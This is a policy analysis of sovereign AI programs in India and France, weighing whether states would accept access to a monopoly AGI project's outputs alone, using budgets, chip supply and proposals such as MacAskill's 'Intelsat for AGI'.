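# National AI Programs and Whether States Would Accept Output-Only Sharing

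## Output-only sharing and how spending can test it

Output-only sharing means letting others use an AI system's answers, services or products while keeping the system itself. The provider holds the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and the computers that train the next model, and it decides who may use either. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, but someone with only an account loses access if the provider closes it.

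Most users of leading chatbots and most governments are already in this position. The arrangement matters more now because several writers on AI policy want only one project, run by a state or group of states, to build the most advanced AI. Such a monopoly might slow a dangerous race and make the weights easier to guard against theft, but everyone outside it would depend on what the project chose to share. Proponents tend to assume that outsiders will accept this if the benefits are good enough.

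Government behaviour gives some reason to doubt that states would accept output-only sharing. India, France, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia all back AI models or data centres at home, although they can buy foreign AI. These are sovereign AI programs, meaning government-backed efforts to gain domestic control of models, computing or data. Whether they amount to a refusal of output-only sharing depends on what a state lacks when it receives only outputs, and on how much we can infer about a buyer from a purchase.

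### What a state can receive

A state can get six rather different things from a foreign AI project. The table runs roughly from least control to most.

| What the state receives | What it can do without asking | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products, such as a drug or a program | Use the product | Choose what to make and whom to supply |
| Metered access to a model over the internet | Build services on the model while access lasts | Raise the price, refuse requests, cut the state off |
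| A locally hosted copy, under licence | Keep its data at home and adapt the model within limits | Inspect the host, forbid changes, withhold the next version |
| The weights outright | Run, copy and alter the model indefinitely | Withhold the next version |
| The means to train: chips, staff, data, methods | Build its own next model | Refuse further chips, if it controls the supply |
| Decision rights: a vote or a veto | Block or shape some of the project's choices | Outvote the state |

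Metered access usually means an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's computers, with the customer paying by the amount of text. The provider decides where to sell it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) lists the UN members that OpenAI did not serve in January 2025: Belarus, China, North Korea, Iran, Russia, Syria and Venezuela. Price can also exclude people. A year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of average yearly income in the poorest countries.

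A locally hosted copy is harder to classify. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches a frontier project led by the United States with its allies. The project could serve users in every member state from its own data centres, or it could send the weights, under guard, to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would train the model a little further for local uses and sell access at home. Belfield likens the second option to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad. Inspectors would monitor the licensees, much as they monitor reactors, to stop anyone copying the weights or training dangerous skills into the model. The state would have the model on its soil and get faster service, but it could run the model only with permission.

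A state that holds a model's weights can use it without permission, and every state can already download open-weight models. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and published weights let poorer developers study and build on them without that expense. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit of open weights that they spread the capacity to develop, evaluate and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the weights come without the chips to run them at scale, and a developer that publishes its model this year may keep the next one to itself.

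Suppliers have the most control over chips. As Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while AI chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, so a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. A state that owns a model but imports the hardware still depends on its hardware supplier. Renting computing over the cloud makes it more dependent, because the owner can turn the service off. Any one ingredient is also of little use without the others. Dennis and colleagues note, for example, that chips do not help much in a country without the engineers to use them.

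Decision rights come last in the table, but they are largely independent of the other rows, since a state can have a vote in a project without the weights, or a copy of the weights without a vote. Belfield expects allies to get neither a vote nor a veto. Consensus and majority voting both risk gridlock or a decision that goes against Washington, so the US government would probably make the decisions itself and inform and consult its allies. Allies could still complain or leave, but leaving is only worth much to a state that has an alternative. That is one reason for a state to want its own capability, meaning the ability to train, hold and run a model without another party's permission.

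Output-only sharing covers the first two rows of the table. It can also come with money, which is not in the table. In a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dennis and colleagues divide "benefit sharing" into sharing the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Their access category ranges from applications through APIs to open weights, so it covers both outputs and capability.

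They also distinguish three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the foreign policy of the leading AI states, which can trade benefits for support. Technological self-determination is a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own needs, without undue outside control. Cheap access and cash may do a lot for growth and almost nothing for self-determination. They could even weaken it. If a provider withdraws benefits that a country had planned around, the country may end up more vulnerable than before the offer. The terms may also forbid the recipient to develop competing models.

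In a serious counterargument, Dennis and colleagues reason that if leading states could credibly promise a share of the gains, another state might do better to cut its own AI spending and enjoy the shared benefits than to enter a risky race. This depends on the promise being credible, because a state that doubts it has good reason to keep building its own AI.

### What the proposals would share

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out the terms of a monopoly project in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than the people who do it now. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network.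 He presents it as work in progress that he does not intend to pursue, and he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but he does specify what outsiders would get, including the percentages.

Nine states would found the project. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany supply essential parts of the chip industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan to make Chinese membership more likely. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other states and large companies could buy another 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% is for countries "in good standing".

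India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are not among the founders. They could buy in as ordinary members or settle for good standing.

A state earns good standing by verifiably not training any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run) unless the project agrees, and by not attacking the members. In return, it could trade in AI products and buy cheap, restricted API access to the models the project chose to open up. It would also receive its part of the 10%. The members would promise it a fair share of newly valuable resources, and promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty or persecute people on its soil. States that refuse these terms would lose all AI-related trade.

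MacAskill's reason for including the sovereignty pledge in a technology agreement is that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, so everyone outside it would need credible reassurance about what comes later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* develops this argument. However, the project's members would be responsible for enforcing its agreements, and they are the states the pledge is meant to restrain.

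The equity is easier to value. Half of the 10% would be split equally among countries and half by population. If nearly every state qualified, India would own about 0.9% of the project and the UAE about 0.03%. In a company that did most of the world's work, a 0.9% stake would be worth an enormous amount. It would probably carry no influence. The plan allocates votes by equity, but MacAskill lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership. The members would also vote on whether a given outsider was still in good standing.

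For a government with its own AI program, the clause about chips may matter most. The training limit alone is mild. Belfield puts the training run of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so a state in good standing could lawfully train a model with fifty times as much computing, at least until the project changed the limit. But only members may buy frontier chips, which MacAskill defines as Nvidia's H100 or better. A state in good standing could keep its national program, but it would have to train on weaker hardware or on whatever it already owned, and the program would become outdated.

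Founders would hold more control, though less than the word "founder" suggests. With 52% of the votes, the US could carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions include the choice of the company that builds the AI, the limits on the values it is trained to follow, and the release of any weights. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which is six of the nine. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so if they all agree they can pass a major decision without any other votes.

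The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and only six founders together could unlock them. Half of the computing would be in the US and half in the other founding states, with kill switches within reach of every founder's leadership. This is meant to stop the US from taking over the data centres once AGI exists, although MacAskill concedes that the US might never accept the switches. Britain or Japan would therefore share in a collective veto but could not run a model alone. Members of the satellite organisation Intelsat had fuller access. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, they received technical information as well as service and returns on their investment.

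Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving countries other than the US meaningful influence over only a small number of decisions, to make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

Two proposals from 2023 give much less detail about their terms. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one secure facility as the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatory states would make their cloud companies block every other training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 operations. That is a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, so it would rule out many national models that the Forethought plan would allow. Signatories would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs and later including profits from general-purpose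 systems. The facility would release research only after vetting it, even to signatories. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would still have strong incentives to join, for the economic benefits and the greater safety, but they say they do not address political feasibility.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute access to it, much as Gavi helps poor countries obtain vaccines. The Collaborative would not be a monopoly, and it could price access fairly and pay for training and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that the offer of membership could persuade states to join a system of common rules, and that a neutral group with strong AI of its own would make falling behind less disastrous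 for any one country. But they note that reassuring a broad coalition would require putting powerful AI under its control, which is difficult to do without spreading dangerous technology, so they expect restrictions on moving the model weights.

These writers reason about what states ought to find attractive, but none of them tests that reasoning against what states have done when they could already buy AI from abroad.

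### What a purchase can reveal

Economists can infer what people prefer from what they buy, which helps when statements are unreliable evidence. Paul Samuelson proposed this approach, now known as revealed preference, in 1938. In the textbook version, a shopper facing prices *p* picks basket *a*. If another basket *b* would have cost no more at those prices (*p·b ≤ p·a*), the shopper could have bought *b* but chose *a*, which reveals a preference for *a* over *b*.

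The same reasoning can help estimate how much control is worth. Suppose a ministry could rent a foreign AI service for a hypothetical $10 million a year, but instead spends $50 million a year on a domestic system that does the job no better. The domestic system's other advantages must be worth at least $40 million a year to the ministry. That figure covers all of those advantages together, and control over the model is only one of them.

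A state's spending on its own model is evidence about output-only sharing only if the state could have bought access from a foreign company instead. India, France, the UAE and Saudi Arabia roughly meet this condition, since none of them is on the list of countries that OpenAI refused to serve. But they could buy only ordinary commercial access, and nobody has ever offered them treaty-backed access to a monopoly project. A commercial contract has no treaty behind it, so a state that builds its own model to avoid depending on a company might still trust a treaty. On the other hand, a customer who loses one supplier today can switch to a rival or download an open-weight model, while under a monopoly there would be no rival. This difference alone would lead a government that already pays for independence from a competitive market to pay more for independence from a monopoly.

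Governments could treat a cut-off, the withdrawal of a model by its provider or the provider's government, as a theoretical worry until June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to pull its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Money a government committed after that is better evidence of how it views dependence than money it committed before.

The choice must also have cost the state money. An announced total may include private investment and spending planned for a distant year, and a government that only endorses a private data centre has spent very little. The amount spent also limits what the state could have been trying to buy. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a program with a small fraction of that budget is not an attempt to get a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. It may be a sensible way to get a fallback, a weaker system that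 the state controls and can use during a cut-off.

The hardest condition to meet is that the buyer had no other reason to want what it bought. Most leading models work best in English, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so a government may pay for a model in its own languages even if it trusts foreign suppliers completely. It may want to keep its scientists at home. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. It may also want jobs, exports or prestige. Within the same budget line, one ministry may be paying for jobs and another for control.

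A government may also build its own program to gain bargaining power, a less obvious motive that matters particularly for a monopoly project. MacAskill writes that other democracies could threaten to start their own AGI program, an "Airbus for AGI", to win a place in a US project. The name refers to the European aircraft maker that took on Boeing. A government that builds for this reason may stop once it has a place, but its spending would look just like that of a government that will never give up its own models.

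A lack of spending is also weak evidence that a state would accept output-only sharing. The state may be content with foreign outputs, or it may lack the money to build its own systems.

### Four questions for each country

Public budgets and contracts will rarely meet all these conditions at once. Asking four questions about each country comes as close as the evidence allows.

1. What foreign access was available when the government decided to spend? If the best foreign models were on sale at an ordinary price, the domestic program was a choice. If export rules or a supplier's policy kept them out, it may have been a necessity.

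2. What did the state itself pay for? Money spent counts for more than money announced. A model trained from scratch, without another developer's weights as a starting point, is a different purchase from an adaptation of a foreign base model, and a data centre is different again, since it can run anybody's model.

3. What stays imported, and who can stop it? A program may own its weights and still rely on American chips, a foreign cloud company or another developer's next release. If a foreign government can halt the program by refusing a licence, the state has bought less control than the word "sovereign" implies. It may have judged full control too expensive, or it may have been after something else.

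4. Does the state still buy foreign AI? If its ministries and companies go on paying for foreign models next to the domestic one, then it accepts outputs for ordinary work, and the domestic program is more likely to be insurance, or to serve one of the other motives, than a replacement.

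## India: the IndiaAI Mission

India is a strong test because foreign AI there has been cheap and, for the past year or so, often free. In July 2025 the mobile operator Airtel offered all 360 million of its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an American AI search service, which it valued at ₹17,000, or about $195 (Airtel, 2025). In October Google offered its AI Pro plan free for 18 months to customers of Jio, the mobile network of the conglomerate Reliance, who had unlimited 5G, beginning with those aged 18 to 25 (Woodward and Ben-Yair, 2025, *Partnering with Reliance to bring the best of Google AI*). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid tier, in India that August at ₹399 a month, a little under $5. From 4 November it offered the tier free for a year to users in India, which it described as its second-largest and fastest-growing market (National Herald, 2025,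 *OpenAI's India strategy*).

The companies offered free subscriptions to gain market share, and they decide when the free period ends. ChatGPT Go now renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels, as Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warned on 1 December. Some users who start to cancel are reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month, according to Kanchwala in *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*.

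These offers went to individuals. A ministry that wants AI inside a benefits system needs an API contract or a model on its own servers, which a free chatbot plan doesn't provide. But organisations could also buy foreign AI. Under the same deal with Google, Reliance would promote Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI service for organisations, and widen access to Google Cloud's AI chips (Reliance Industries, *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India's AI Revolution*, 2025).

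The IndiaAI Mission, the national AI program, also predates the giveaways. The Cabinet approved it in March 2024, when Indians could buy leading models at the ordinary price, so the free plans can't explain why it began. The government has continued the mission since foreign AI became nearly free, opening another round of bidding for chips, ordering a large computer of its own and releasing several models.

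### How the mission works

The mission has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (103.7 billion rupees, or about $1.2 billion at 87 rupees to the dollar), according to the OECD. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a government statement to Parliament, lists the seven "pillars" it funds: computing, models, datasets, applications, skills, finance for startups, and safety. The Takshashila Institution's budget analysis, *India AI Mission* (2026), puts computing at over 40% of the planned total.

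Private companies buy and operate most of the IndiaAI Mission's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. The state invites companies to bid to supply time on the chips, and the winners include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, an Indian data-centre company. After three rounds, the lowest bids averaged about ₹115 per GPU-hour, and about ₹140 for Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

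The state can then pay up to 40% of the cost for users who apply for a subsidy. They send a short proposal to a committee, which judges it on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience. This account comes from the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science, whose brief on India's AI infrastructure had support from Amazon Web Services. The brief compares the Indian prices with ₹325 to ₹363 an hour for an older Nvidia chip, the A100, on international clouds. The government's Press Information Bureau advertises more than 38,000 GPUs at ₹65 an hour, compared with an original target of 10,000 GPUs.

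Model developers can get more than this discount. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reports that the government's call for proposals promised them grants, computing credits or both, released as they met milestones, and kept open the option of taking shares in them later. The Takshashila Institution calculates that over 85% of the computing subsidy went to teams building Indian generative models. So although computing is the largest budget line, the state has mostly paid for model-building.

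### What India has spent

The mission spent only ₹19 crore in its first financial year, 2024–25. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the second year, later cut that to ₹800 crore, and has set aside ₹1,000 crore for the third. If the mission spends all of this, it will have used about ₹1,820 crore (roughly $210 million) in three of its five years, or 18% of the announced total. That money has to cover everything from student fellowships to speech models, and it is too little for an attempt at a frontier model.

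The cut was probably not a response to the free subscriptions. Business Standard's *Push for more AI funds* reported that in September 2025, before OpenAI and Google made their offers, officials were already saying that a substantial part of the money was unspent and that they were not considering the industry's wish to double the budget. Total public money for AI is somewhat higher than the mission's accounts show, because a separate research and innovation fund, with ₹20,000 crore budgeted for 2026–27, can lend to AI companies. But that fund also covers energy, biotechnology and quantum computing, and its budget doesn't show how much will go to AI.

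The usual measures of the mission's output also need careful interpretation. In July 2026 the minister for electronics and IT, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told Parliament that the government had identified 20 model proposals for support, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. It had also supported 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Sarvam AI, the startup with the mission's largest model project, received 4,096 H100s, which running continuously would use that many hours in about three months.

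The figure of 9.3 million hours probably leaves out most of the computing that went to the model developers. At ₹60 an hour, which is 40% of the hourly price of a high-end chip, the subsidy on those hours comes to about ₹56 crore. The Takshashila Institution puts the computing subsidy at over ₹1,100 crore, about twenty times as much. The whole mission was due to have spent only about ₹820 crore by March 2026, so the institution's figure most likely includes subsidies that the government had approved but not yet paid.

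### The models

Sarvam, based in Bengaluru, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (weights, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size). BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has produced multilingual models including Param2 and plans models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Soket and ZenteiQ released models in November 2026 (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models*, 2026), as did the team behind Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

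| Developer | Released models | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 30 and 105 billion parameters | Indian languages, reasoning, public services |
| BharatGen | Param2 and other multilingual models | Farming, finance, law, health, education |
| Gnani.ai | Speech-to-speech model | Spoken conversation |
| Avataar AI | Video generation model | Farming, health care, government |
| Soket | EKA-1 | Mathematics, code, banking, cybersecurity |
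| ZenteiQ | Dhīr 2B and 5B | Offline work with documents, including in defence |
| Chariot | Chariot-1 text and speech models | English and Indian languages |

The small Dhīr models can run offline on a phone. This is useful to a government worried about a cut-off, and it doesn't require a frontier model. Chariot trained its models from scratch in India.

None of these models is at the frontier. The Takshashila Institution wrote in February 2026 that the most advanced reasoning still came from American and Chinese laboratories. Direct comparison is difficult because India has no settled way of benchmarking the models it funds, as the Centre for Society and Policy notes. Training compute gives a rough idea of the gap. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, Sarvam's 4,096 chips would do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in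 three months, around two-thirds of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. Training methods have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so Sarvam's model may well be better than this suggests, but the leading laboratories have those methods too.

The Centre for Society and Policy estimates that a single frontier training run can need 10,000 to 20,000 GPUs. India has that many in total, but it spreads them thinly across institutions. Gathering enough for one large run would take them away from many of the users the mission exists to serve.

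By the same arithmetic, two monopoly proposals would affect India very differently. Sarvam's chips would pass the limit suggested by Hausenloy and colleagues, 10^24 operations, in about a week, but could run for nineteen years under MacAskill's limit of 10^27.

Language is the models' main advantage. An AI model reads text in pieces called tokens, and customers usually pay by the token. A system built mainly around English tends to break Indian scripts into many small pieces, so the same sentence costs more and takes longer to process. Chariot uses a shared alphabet that maps 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 letters. The company reports that Indian text then needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's method, and that its model performs 5 to 8% better on Indian languages with the same amount of computing. These are the developer's own figures, announced at a government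 launch, but they point to a reason for building models that is unrelated to fear of a cut-off.

### Who uses them, and why the government wants them

There is much less evidence about use than about launches. In August 2026 the government told Parliament that public institutions had deployed 20 AI solutions from the mission's competitions, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Several departments also use translation services from Bhashini, a government program for Indian languages that began before the mission. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, many Indian startups and large companies still rely heavily on OpenAI's models, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, which are easier to build on.

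"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026. The government is therefore likely to encourage its suppliers to sell spare computing to customers abroad. It plans to buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance and allocate it as people apply. Buying every hour at the average price of ₹115 would cost about ₹5,000 crore, nearly half of the mission's budget. Until now the government has mostly subsidised actual use, but under the new terms it would bear the risk of paying for time that nobody uses.

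Reliance is involved in both India's AI program and the distribution of a foreign model. Its Jio Platforms supplies chips to the mission, and the Centre for Society and Policy lists Jio as a partner in BharatGen, while Jio's customers get Gemini free. The government does not seem to regard this as a conflict. It also has not treated its own models as a reason to do without foreign ones. After the June 2026 cut-off, Prime Minister Narendra Modi appealed for access.

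Officials give several reasons for the program. In his July reply, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission was meant to create economic opportunities and jobs while addressing the risks of AI. Two weeks later his junior minister, Jitin Prasada, described the government's AI and semiconductor programs as a way to reduce dependence on overseas technology. At the November launch of EKA-1 and Dhīr, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, spoke of strategic autonomy. The Press Information Bureau cites public services, local languages and self-reliance together.

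Vaishnaw told reporters in November that India aimed to become "the application capital of the world," according to Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*. He meant putting AI models to work in areas like farming, health care and education. A country can do that with someone else's model, so this ambition is compatible with output-only sharing if access is cheap and reliable. The spending on Indian models makes more sense as a way to cover languages that foreign companies serve badly and to have a fallback. Both cost far less than competing at the frontier, which fits the budget.

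### A small stake and a larger fund

The Indian state may not control even an Indian model, because developers in the program keep the intellectual property. Soket describes EKA-1 as open, and the government can offer models to the public through AIKosh, its platform for datasets and models. But if a developer keeps its weights private, the government depends on that company. The government has legal power over an Indian company that it doesn't have over OpenAI, and this may be all the control it wants.

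The government may also become a shareholder in Sarvam. In June 2026 the Economic Times reported that the government expected to own 1 to 2% of the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The government would pay no cash, because Sarvam had issued it convertible debentures, a form of debt that turns into shares, in return for subsidised GPUs. The debentures would convert during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, which would make the stake worth $15 million to $30 million. Private investors led by HCLTech, an Indian IT company, put in $234 million in the first part of the round.

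An official said the state's support should be reflected in some form of value even without a direct investment, which is an argument for getting a return on public money. A shareholder with 1 or 2% normally has little say in what a company does, and nothing in the report suggests that the state would have a veto over a sale or over who may use the models.

A fund larger than the IndiaAI Mission is under discussion. On 29 September 2026 the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported that KBS Sidhu had urged the central government to reserve a fair share of a ₹20,000 crore National Frontier AI and Compute Fund for the state of Punjab. The fund would total about $2.3 billion, nearly twice the mission's announced budget and more than ten times what the mission will have spent by March 2027. It could pay for a serious attempt at a large model, and the word "frontier" suggests a different aim from the mission's.

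But Sidhu's request for money from the fund does not show that the Cabinet has approved it. There is also reason to be cautious about the ₹20,000 crore figure, because an earlier minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, promised to double the mission's outlay to the same amount, according to Inc42's *Govt To Double IndiaAI Mission’s Outlay To INR 20,000 Cr*, and in October 2026 the press still gave the budget as ₹10,372 crore. If the Cabinet does approve the fund, the approval will be better evidence than the mission, because it will come after the June 2026 cut-off.

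### What stays foreign

India imports almost all of its GPUs and other AI chips. The companies in the mission supply processors from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, all American companies. India's public supercomputers also run mostly on foreign hardware and proprietary software. The government has approved 12 semiconductor projects with ₹1.64 lakh crore (about $19 billion) of committed investment, and three have begun commercial production. But in November 2026 Vaishnaw was still finalising a plan for an Indian GPU. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the supply of GPUs for rent in India. The Centre for Society and Policy warns that export controls or a political dispute could restrict access to the best chips.

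The centre argues that India doesn't need to make everything itself and recommends agreements with other governments to secure a predictable supply. That advice suits Amazon, which supported the work, though India seems to have little alternative in the next few years.

The physicist and columnist Nishant Sahdev argues in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026) that the mission should spend its money on data. He says that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, that the chips India subsidises will be close to scrap in about eight years, and that the country's real advantage is its languages. His view has some support, since a public campaign to collect voice samples for Bhashini had gathered fewer than 80,000 usable ones by late 2025. But he assumes that India will always be able to buy the cheaper chips. If a foreign government might refuse to sell them,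 chips already in Indian data centres are worth more than their market price, at least until they wear out.

A monopoly project could put the most pressure on India by restricting its chip purchases. MacAskill's plan would let only members buy chips at the level of the H100 or above. Of the first 18,693 GPUs that companies agreed to supply to the mission, 12,896 were H100s and 1,480 were H200s, the next model up. As a non-member in good standing, India would still be allowed to train models far larger than Sarvam's, but it could not replace about three-quarters of those chips when they wore out.

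## France: state support for Mistral

French ministers have backed a single company, Mistral AI. The private Paris firm, launched three years ago, trains its own models, runs data centres and sells access to both. The defence ministry's AI agency made its first cooperation agreement with Mistral in March 2025, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all selling to French customers at the time, so the state chose a domestic supplier when it could have bought American AI. It did so more than a year before the June 2026 cut-off.

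### Shares, loans and sites

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, owns shares in Mistral. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists it among the 23 investors in the company's September 2026 funding round. Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly twice its previous valuation, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). Samsung Electronics led the round, and the co-leads were the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund, which the investment firm EQT manages. Nvidia, BlackRock, Andreessen Horowitz and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also took part. Bpifrance probably supplied a small part of the money, since there were 22 other investors, but the announcement doesn't give individual amounts.

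Bpifrance is also a lender. Seven banks financed the purchase of 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised them. Two of the banks, Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, are in the public sector. The loan was limited-recourse, so the lenders rely mainly on the chips and the income from them for repayment, and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. The public banks lent on the same terms as HSBC and the Japanese bank MUFG, betting that Mistral could sell the computing.

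The state's help with sites and power is open to any developer. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the government offered a list of 35 sites for data centres, with faster grid connections. Mistral will need this help more than most. It has 44 megawatts of capacity and wants 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. According to Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Mistral wants 1 gigawatt by 2030, which is about the output of a nuclear reactor.

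President Emmanuel Macron has also promoted the company at home and abroad. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) says this gave Mistral an oversized role for such a young firm, and notes that critics pointed to a gap between the political claims and reality. Mistral now has Gulf partnerships with G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Political backing has been less useful in Brussels. According to La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026), France failed to win European money for Arcadia, a military command system that Mistral is developing with the defence companies Thales and Safran. The winning projects each involved about ten companies from several countries, while Arcadia looked too purely French.

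### Public contracts

The armed forces agreement has the widest scope of Mistral's known public contracts in France. The ministry notified Mistral of the three-year framework on 16 December 2025 and announced it on 8 January. It covers the armed forces, the ministry's own departments and several public bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). The framework sets the terms on which these bodies can place orders but does not commit them to spending a particular sum. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value (Army Recognition, *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*). The 2024 budget included €130 million for all defence AI, which the government plans to double by the end of its current military spending plan.

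The ministry can run Mistral's models on its own premises. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that its uses so far include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on a robot unit called Pendragon. Drafting contracts is ordinary office work that an American model could do. The ministry has a stronger reason to want control in the other two cases, because a supplier able to read the requests would learn about operations, and one able to refuse them might do so in a crisis.

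From December 2025 to June 2026, the state's digital directorate, DINUM, first gave 10,000 officials a chat assistant that ran on Mistral Medium. The finance ministry capped its share of the cost at €129,849 in its *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). On 16 June 2026 the government extended the assistant to about a million state employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026).

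The extension came within days of the American order that made Anthropic withdraw its models. The withdrawal probably made the decision easier to defend, but the November 2025 agreement had already said that the trial should guide purchases from the middle of 2026. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the aim was to avoid depending on tools that foreign powers had developed and to protect the state's data, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026).

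French public administrations have committed little money to AI relative to the state's ambition. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by three government inspectorates, puts commitments between 2023 and 2025 at €8.7 million for DINUM, €26.2 million for government departments and €18.7 million for the public employment service, France Travail. The total of €53.6 million covers every supplier and every kind of AI, and is less than 2% of what Mistral raised from investors in one round.

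Spending has probably risen since. Lecornu also announced a further €655 million (about $740 million) for AI from France 2030, the state's investment plan, to be divided among infrastructure, computing, research and companies. In October 2026 the government was considering limits on officials' use of AI because paying by the token had pushed up its bills, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026).

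### What Mistral sells that OpenAI does not

A customer of a closed American model has only metered access, which the provider or its government can end. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry or a bank can download one, run it on its own servers without an internet connection, and train it further on confidential files. The copy would keep working if Mistral went bankrupt or changed its terms for later models. When Mistral released the weights of its largest model, Large 4, at the end of October, it was pitching the model to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

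Large 4 is expensive to run, which LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) describes as its biggest weakness. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). This design, a mixture of experts, reduces the arithmetic, but the server must still hold the whole model in memory. At one byte per parameter, that is about a terabyte, more than thirteen H100 chips can hold. An organisation that can't afford the hardware can rent it from Mistral or a French cloud company, but it then depends on a supplier again, although one under French law.

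The French state began with what the agreement for its civil service trial calls Mistral's "proprietary models". These ran on a dedicated part of Outscale, a French cloud with the government's SecNumCloud security certificate. This was a locally hosted copy under licence, as defined in the table in the first section. Chinese and American open-weight models were available at the time, and the state could have run one without permission. It chose a licence from a French company, so the supplier's nationality seems to have mattered more to it than holding the weights outright. Officials may also have wanted technical support from the supplier.

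### American chips and foreign shareholders

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. That is about as many chips as India gave Sarvam, though each is roughly two and a half times as fast as Sarvam's H100s. No European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips. If the US government stopped Nvidia from selling to France, Mistral could keep using the chips and models it has, but it could not expand, and its models would fall behind within a generation or two.

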